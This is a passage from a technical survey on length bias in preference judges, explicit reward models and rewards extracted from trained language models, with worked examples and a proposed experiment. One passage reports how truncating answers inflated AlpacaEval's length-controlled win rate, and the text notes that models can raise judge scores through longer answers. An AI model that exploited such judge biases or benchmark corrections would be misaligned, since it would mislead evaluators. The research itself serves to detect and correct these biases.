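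The corrections so far need the models' probabilities, which many companies don't provide. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use only sampled text. For each prompt, they take one response from the trained model and $K$ responses from the baseline model, and train a separate network to pick out the trained model's response. The network gives each response a number $R$, and its probability of choosing response $i$ is

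$$\frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{K}e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

By Bayes' rule, the correct probability is proportional to $\pi(y_i\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)$, where the baseline serves as the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible network therefore outputs the log-ratio plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, without computing any token's probability.

The network takes the whole response as input and outputs one number, so its own errors don't add up token by token. But it is trained to match the policy's log-ratio, which includes any drift. Suppose the trained model stops at each token with probability 1/200 and the baseline with probability 1/100, while all their other choices are the same. The log-ratio is −0.19 for a response of 100 tokens and 1.32 for one of 400. Only length then helps distinguish the two models' responses, and a perfect network would learn to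 add about 0.005 nats of reward per token.

The scale of the output is less certain than the order. Once the network can easily distinguish the two models, the loss is close to zero whether the gap is 10 nats or 40, and random samples from the baseline model will almost never include the rare texts needed to tell these cases apart. This may limit how much of a very large drift the network can reproduce, but it limits large differences in reward just as much.

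Beigi and colleagues report a correlation of at least 0.89 between the network's output and the true reward in all their settings, including one where the reward favoured verbose responses. They wanted a high correlation there because IR³ is meant to reconstruct the flawed reward and then find the features responsible. This result doesn't show whether the network would stay free of length effects when the true reward has none.

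A change in sampling would remove length from the target. Instead of drawing the baseline responses at random, one could draw only those with the same number of tokens as the trained model's response. With $p_\pi(n\mid x)$ and $p_{\text{ref}}(n\mid x)$ as the probabilities that the two models write exactly $n$ tokens, the best network would then output, up to a constant for each prompt and length,

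$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\pi(n\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(n\mid x)}$$

Any part of the reward that depends only on length cancels, whether or not it grows by a fixed amount per token. The training comparisons do not determine the constant for each length, so one would have to set it to zero or compare only responses of equal length. Every response in the stopping example would then score zero, which is correct if the trained model writes longer responses because of an accident of training, but wrong if the annotators wanted longer responses.

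## Length bias and what annotators prefer

Whether to remove a length effect from an extracted reward depends on where it came from. Suppose someone asks how to remove limescale from a kettle. One answer has 100 tokens, another has 150, and the extracted reward of the longer answer is higher by 1. At least five things could have produced this gap:

- The annotators want longer answers. They find brief replies curt and would choose the longer answer even if they knew that the extra sentences contained nothing useful.
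- The annotators want content that takes more words. The longer answer also advises boiling fresh water once before making tea.
- The annotators use length as a shortcut for quality. They know little about limescale, have thirty seconds per pair, and assume that the longer answer is more thorough.
- The sampled pairs confound length with quality. A strong model wrote most of the long answers in the dataset and a weak model wrote most of the short ones. The annotators judged only the content, but length predicts their choices, so a model can learn to reward it.
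- The extraction adds the effect. At β = 0.1, a drift of 0.2 nats per token gives the longer answer 10 extra nats, or 1 unit of reward.

Only the extraction error comes from adding up per-token terms. An explicit reward model could show any of the other effects.

One way to tell them apart is to pad the 100-token answer to 150 tokens with sentences that add no information. The table shows whether the padded version should beat the original if only one source is at work:

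| Source | Hurried annotators | Careful annotators | Explicit reward model, same labels | Extracted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wish for longer answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Content that takes more words | No | No | No | No |
| Length as a shortcut | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Confounded pairs | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Extraction error | No | No | No | Yes |

The row for content applies only if the models learned to recognize the useful advice. If they instead learned that answers with more tokens tend to win, their results would look like those for confounded pairs. One can test for the content itself by adding the advice about boiling water to the short answer and cutting another sentence to keep it at 100 tokens. An effect can also have several causes at once, in which case the size of each change matters more than whether there is one.

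### What the probabilities leave undecided

Nobody can work out from a trained model's probabilities alone how much its annotators cared about length. The argument has four premises:

1. Training reached the exact optimum, and the person extracting the reward knows β and has the right reference model.
2. The optimal policy depends only on the reward that training maximized, up to a constant for each prompt.
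3. The reward that training maximized is the annotators' reward minus any penalty the developers applied.
4. The person extracting the reward has the two models' probabilities and no other information.

Write $n$ for the number of tokens and $q$ for the part of the annotators' reward that doesn't depend on $n$. Two developers could then train models as follows:

| | Annotators' reward | Developers' penalty | Reward that training maximized |
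|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 | $q+0.02n$ | none | $q+0.02n$ |
| Developer 2 | $q+0.05n$ | $0.03n$ | $q+0.02n$ |

Both developers end up with the same optimal policy, so extraction returns $q+0.02n$ for both, even though Developer 2's annotators cared two and a half times as much about length as Developer 1's. Annotators who slightly disliked length could also lead to this result if the developers had added a bonus for long responses.

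If we don't assume exact optimality, the annotators' reward could also be $q$ alone, and the $0.02n$ could come from a drift of 0.2 nats per token at β = 0.1.

The training objective can resolve the ambiguity. If the developers publish their loss, one can add any length penalty back to the extracted reward, as with the penalized DPO of Park and colleagues.

The preference data can also distinguish the two developers, without using the policy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, when two responses have equal $q$ and differ by 50 tokens, Developer 1's annotators choose the longer one 73% of the time and Developer 2's annotators choose it 92% of the time. With 100 independent comparisons, the standard error of either rate is at most about 4.4 percentage points, so the two rates are easy to tell apart. However, pairs with equal $q$ are hard to find in a dataset not built for this purpose.

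New comparisons avoid that difficulty because the researcher can edit responses to have the same content but different lengths. They also don't require the developers' cooperation. But they measure the preferences of the new annotators, who may differ from the people whose choices trained the model.

Even if we knew the annotators' reward completely, we would still have to decide whether the advice about boiling water belongs to $q$ or to length.

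### Length as a cause, a consequence or a marker

Length can affect quality, as when a user asks for a ten-minute bedtime story and gets one that lasts two minutes. Length can also result from quality, as when an answer is longer because it covers one more necessary step. Or a third factor, such as the strength of the model that wrote the answer, can affect both.

Controlling for length treats all three the same, so it can remove a real difference in quality, as regression did with the reasoning problems in the previous section.

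The correction can also create a false difference. Suppose the advice on boiling water is worth 1 unit of reward and length itself is worth nothing. If only half of the 150-token answers contain the advice and the rest contain padding, a regression gives a slope of 0.01 per token. After the correction, the useful long answer scores 0.5 above the short one instead of 1. The padded answer scores 0.5 below the short one, although the two are equally good.

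Controlling for length is most justified when someone will optimize against the score. A preference that annotators showed between answers of 100 and 150 tokens is poor evidence about answers of 1,500 tokens, which a model trained to raise the score may produce. Annotators also don't experience all the drawbacks of length, such as the time eventual users spend reading. If the aim is instead to learn what the annotators preferred, there is a stronger case for leaving length in, because removing a preference that concerns length would give the wrong answer. For extraction, it seems best to subtract only measured drift and to state any further penalty separately, as a choice about how to use the reward.

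### Length-controlled evaluation

Much of the evidence on judges comes from benchmarks that compare whole models. AlpacaEval has a model answer 805 instructions, and a version of GPT-4 compares each answer with that of a baseline model. The win rates it produced were easy to raise with longer answers, so Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to the judge's choices. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, the predicted probability that $m$ wins is

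$$\sigma\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The $\theta$ terms describe the models' general strength, and the last term describes how their results vary with the instruction's difficulty. In the middle term, $\ell_m-\ell_b$ is the difference in length and $s$ is its standard deviation. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the middle term set to zero.

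If two models are equally strong and $\phi_{m,b}=1$, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 68% of the time, and an answer three standard deviations longer wins 73%. The tanh function makes the effect level off, which suits a judge whose preference for longer answers stops growing. It would suit an extracted reward badly, because a constant drift per token keeps adding up as the response gets longer.

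To see how easily models could exploit length, Dubois and colleagues asked them to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows win rates in percent:

| Model | Raw: concise, standard, verbose | Length-controlled: concise, standard, verbose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Preview (the baseline) | 22.9, 50.0, 64.3 | 41.9, 50.0, 51.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7, 18.3, 24.6 | 23.0, 23.7, 23.2 |
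| Claude 2.1 | 9.2, 15.7, 24.4 | 18.2, 25.3, 30.3 |

The correction removes nearly all of the variation for Mixtral but leaves a range of 12 points for Claude 2.1. Its detailed answers may really have been better, or the regression may have missed part of the length effect. It is impossible to tell from the win rates which explanation is right, because the instruction to give more detail changed content and length together.

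The correction also brought the ranking of models closer to human votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement has a bootstrap p-value of 0.07. If controlling the judge for length improves its agreement with Arena's voters, the judge probably gave length more weight than they did. The voters may still have favoured long answers, and the developers had found similar biases in people in earlier work on AlpacaEval's data.

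Dubois and colleagues describe length as an undesirable mediator. The choice of model affects length, which in turn affects the judge. The length-controlled figure estimates how the model would do without this indirect effect. They acknowledge that this assumes one wants to compare models as if their outputs had equal length. That comparison may be of little interest when an answer is longer because it covers more.

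They also found a way to abuse the correction. A developer can cut a model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. Short answers then almost always lose, which is an extreme case of confounded pairs, and the regression attributes the losses to length. When they did this to GPT-4's outputs, the length-controlled win rate rose to 25.9%, while the raw rate was 3.7%. A mild penalty on large values of $\phi_{m,b}$ reduced the controlled rate to 12.2%.

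The regression can also be unreliable without an attack. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that it needs both long and short responses from every model, and that AlpacaEval does not check for them. If a model always writes more than the baseline, the data contain no direct evidence of how it would perform at equal length. The same applies to an extracted reward when all of a policy's responses to a prompt have similar lengths.

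### Style control in human votes

Chatbot Arena's ranking now has a similar correction for human votes. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) controlled for length and Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold text, and the ranking changed. When the style features were put on a common scale, length had by far the largest effect and Markdown was secondary.

This is good evidence that length predicts human choices, but it doesn't show why. Annotators might vote for a longer response because they prefer length itself, because the extra content is useful, or because they use length as a shortcut for judging quality. The coefficient for length combines these effects. It can also be confounded if the models that write longer responses are better in ways the regression doesn't capture.

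Later rankings control for more features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds controls for emoji count and the response's sentiment, on a scale from very negative to very positive. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, with rankings from September 2025, controls for response length, Markdown and loading time. Controlling for a feature can remove confounding, but it can also remove part of what users liked. In its post on sentiment control, the LMArena team warns that the analysis is observational and that positive sentiment might be intrinsically linked to answer quality, a caution that applies at least as much to length.

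Agreement with votes is also an incomplete test of a judge. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between the preferences of language model judges and more concrete measures of alignment.

### Experiments that edit the length

Editing a response gives stronger evidence about length than comparing different responses, because much of the content can stay the same. However, the editor usually changes other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by rewriting each response twice. GPT-4o makes a short answer longer, then shortens the result. *RATE* compares the rewards of the two rewrites and leaves out the original, so that any general tidying by GPT-4o affects both texts being compared.

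They print eight examples from ELI5, a collection of answers to everyday questions, with scores from ArmoRM, an explicit reward model. These examples show how much the second rewrite can matter. The last two columns give the estimated effect of being longer:

| Original answer | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect, one rewrite | Effect, two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooter games (short) | 0.117 | 0.155 (longer) | 0.147 (shorter) | 0.038 | 0.007 |
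| The website Digg (long) | 0.137 | 0.113 (shorter) | 0.110 (longer) | 0.024 | −0.003 |
| Average of all eight | | | | 0.019 | 0.002 |

The original answer about shooter games was carelessly typed. Its score rose mainly because GPT-4o cleaned it up, and most of the gain remained after GPT-4o shortened the text again. Eight examples are too few for a reliable average, and 0.002 could easily be due to chance. But the full experiments, which covered several leading reward models, also found much larger length effects from simply comparing long and short responses than from the double rewrite. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons.

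They also tested the method using a sentiment classifier as the reward model, since length should barely affect its output. They selected film reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. As this correlation grew, the simple comparison showed a growing length effect, while the estimate from the double rewrite stayed near zero.

The proof that the method works assumes that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the reward independently of the attribute under study. The first assumption is harder to defend for length. When GPT-4o lengthened an answer about solid-state drives, it added explanations, and a request for a shorter version tends to remove some. The measured effect therefore combines length with whatever content the rewriter adds or removes, so it can't separate a preference for length from one for content.

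The second assumption is likely to fail for an extracted reward. Suppose GPT-4o's style lowers every per-token term by 0.05 nats. The total falls by 5 nats for a 100-token rewrite and by 7.5 nats for a 150-token one, so subtracting one from the other leaves 2.5 nats. The double rewrite would correctly show that the extracted reward depends on length for GPT-4o's text, but the effect could be different for the policy's text.

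Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to vary length and content separately. They split response quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and information mass, which they measured by conditional entropy. GPT-4 judged altered responses against its own ordinary ones, so a 50% win rate means the change had no effect. When they pasted the same response three times, the win rate fell below 50%. Lengthy responses full of broad, unrelated details also lost clearly. Requests for detailed answers raised the win rate, and requests for concise ones lowered it.

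These results suggest that GPT-4 rewards the content that takes more words, rather than length alone. They are weaker evidence that GPT-4 doesn't use length as a shortcut for judging quality, because three identical copies are an obvious defect, and a judge that notices them could still overrate subtle padding. In one case Hu and colleagues describe, GPT-4 chose a long answer about whether a tweet was offensive, while people chose the concise one. When both answers had similar lengths, GPT-4 and the people agreed.

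Padding a response with copied text would also be a poor test of an extracted reward. Once the copying has begun, both models can predict the copied tokens almost perfectly, so most of the terms they add to the reward are close to zero. Padding with new text would show drift more clearly.

Hu and colleagues also built AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval in which each baseline answer falls in the same length range as the model's answer. They compared Tülu 2 models before and after DPO at three sizes, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. DPO raised win rates on both benchmarks, but by more on AlpacaEval, so part of the apparent improvement was associated with answer length.

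Quality is easier to hold fixed in mathematics. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five explicit reward models three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer of similar length (184) and a verbose correct answer (477). If verbosity doesn't affect a reward model's preferences, the model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose.

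All five models failed this test, but in different directions. An older model based on DeBERTa favoured verbose answers, while several newer ones penalized them so much that they sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this penalty to training data that developers selected to eliminate a preference for length.

The pooled correlation is also misleading for Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models. On RewardBench 2, a collection of varied prompts and responses, its reward had a rank correlation of 0.27 with length, even though the model already penalized verbosity too much. Someone who saw only the correlation might wrongly add a length penalty.

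### Causal methods for reward models

Several recent methods try to build a reward model that ignores length or other unwanted features. They make different assumptions, but all start from an explicit reward model.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, give conditions for recovering the features that don't depend on a measured nuisance variable $S$, such as length. They assume that hidden variables generate the text through an invertible function, so the text determines them completely. Some of these variables depend on $S$ and the rest are independent of it. If changes in $S$ affect the dependent variables in varied enough ways, the method can recover the independent ones up to an invertible transformation. Two different values of $S$ can be enough for this. A reward model trained on the recovered variables can't respond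 to $S$.

The guarantee concerns statistical independence, not what annotators value. Advice that usually makes an answer longer is not independent of length. With length as $S$, the method would therefore discard the advice about boiling water as spurious.

A second theorem uses several annotators instead of a measured nuisance variable. It assumes that each annotator's reward is a linear function of a few hidden variables and that the weights vary enough between annotators, and it shows how to recover the features that influence all of them. These shared features are the right ones if every annotator responds to every genuine feature and no spurious feature influences everyone. If all annotators use length as a shortcut, the recovered features will include length, even though it is spurious. Ng and colleagues state that no method could distinguish such a shortcut from a genuine preference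 in this setting. The two developers illustrate the same limit, which here arises in the labels.

The experiments on text used shortcuts other than length. One experiment added "Yes, you are right." to training responses so that the phrase predicted correctness, then weakened that connection in the test data. The method's worst accuracy across the tests was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model. On a second shortcut, the figures were 60% and 31%. Both improvements are large, but the method was still wrong nearly 40% of the time in its worst tests.

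In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present CausalRM, which splits a response's internal representation into a causal part and a non-causal part and computes the reward only from the causal part. Training removes information from the non-causal part that an additional network could use to predict preferences. The method doesn't require anyone to name the nuisance variable, but they assume that length belongs to the non-causal part.

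This objective does not enforce that assumption. If length predicts the labels, keeping it in the causal part can lower the loss, and training with the additional network favors removing it from the non-causal part. Limiting how much information the causal part can hold may discourage this, but the limit applies equally to every feature. CausalRM therefore protects less against annotators' shortcuts than its name suggests.

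It did produce a flat reward across lengths in one test. Yang and colleagues grouped the preferred solutions to mathematics problems by length, and the average reward varied between groups with a standard deviation of only 0.03. The other reward models mostly gave longer solutions lower rewards. However, the groups contain solutions to different problems, so difficulty varies with length. Comparing edited versions of the same solution would be a better test. Overall accuracy on preference pairs from the mathematics test sets still rose, from 67.9% for a standard reward model to 70.1%.

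Fein and colleagues correct a reward model after training. They take its internal representations of verbose and concise correct answers and compute the difference between the two averages. This difference is a direction $\mathbf p$, scaled to length 1, and they remove it from the representation $\mathbf h$ of every new response:

$$\mathbf h_{\text{new}}=\mathbf h-(\mathbf p^\top\mathbf h)\,\mathbf p$$

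The method assumes that a single direction contains most of the length effect and little other useful information. It can raise or lower a reward model's preference for long answers, whereas a fixed penalty per token can only lower it. For the DeBERTa model, the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, which is a desirable change for a model that penalized verbosity.

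The correction also worked when the reward models chose among 64 responses to one prompt. On AlpacaEval prompts, with directions fitted to similar prompts, the average absolute correlation within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On mathematics problems it fell from 0.076 to 0.007, while the accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 dropped from 70.1% to 69.3%.

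Other biases were harder to remove this way. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the reward model otherwise got right, the five models favored that answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement also removed agreement with users who were right. The rewards also correlated with how typical a response was of particular language models, at about 0.1 on average and between 0.2 and 0.4 in absolute value for some of them. This bias would be hard to remove from an extracted reward, because that reward is a log-ratio, which measures how much more typical a response is of the policy than of the reference model.

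None of the three methods can be applied to log-ratios without changes. An explicit reward model can work without information about length because its only task is to produce a score. A policy also has to generate the response and end it, so it needs the information that governs length. Removing a direction from its internal representations would change the probability of every token, and small unintended changes could add up over a long response.

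Developers could reduce the log-ratio's dependence on length indirectly, by training a policy on a debiased reward with the usual KL penalty. At the exact optimum, the policy's log-ratio would be as independent of length as the reward, but drift away from the optimum could bring the dependence back.

### An experiment with known length preferences

To separate the sources, one could train models on labels with a known preference for length and then score edited responses to the same prompts. Mathematics problems are convenient because a program can check correctness, which serves as $q$. The researchers would generate labels from the Bradley–Terry model with a chosen reward, and train both a DPO policy and an explicit reward model on the same pairs. For the policies, four versions would cover most of the possibilities:

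| Reward behind the labels | Penalty in training | Pairs | Faithful slope per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q$ | none | length unrelated to correctness | 0 |
| $q+0.02n$ | none | length unrelated to correctness | 0.02 |
| $q+0.05n$ | $0.03n$ | length unrelated to correctness | 0.02 |
| $q$ | none | correct answers usually longer | 0 |

After training, each model would score four versions of the same solution: the original, one with padding, one with useful explanation, and one rewritten twice. Correctness stays fixed, so the slope of the reward against the number of tokens should match the last column. If the labels follow $q$ alone and length is unrelated to correctness, a slope of 0.004 in the extracted reward and zero in the explicit one would suggest that the extraction introduces the length bias. At β = 0.1, that slope is a drift of 0.04 nats per token. If both slopes are positive only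 when correct answers are usually longer, the bias comes from the sampled pairs.

The two versions with an expected slope of 0.02 test the identification argument. If their extracted rewards agree within the variation between training runs, researchers can't tell from the models that one set of labels favoured length more strongly. They should score the policy's responses separately from the reference model's, since the average term depends on which model generated the text.

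Existing studies have tried parts of this design. Singhal and colleagues trained policies on a reward that depended only on length, but they used PPO and did not extract a reward. Ng and colleagues planted known shortcuts in preference data and tested explicit reward models. Reber and colleagues and Fein and colleagues also studied explicit reward models, and they edited the lengths of responses. None of these studies combined known length preferences, extracted rewards and edited responses.

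Generated labels can't show whether people want length or use it as a shortcut. To find out, the researchers would need to give the padded and unpadded solutions to two groups of annotators, one in a hurry and one with time to check every step. If only the hurried group prefers padding, those annotators are using length as a shortcut.
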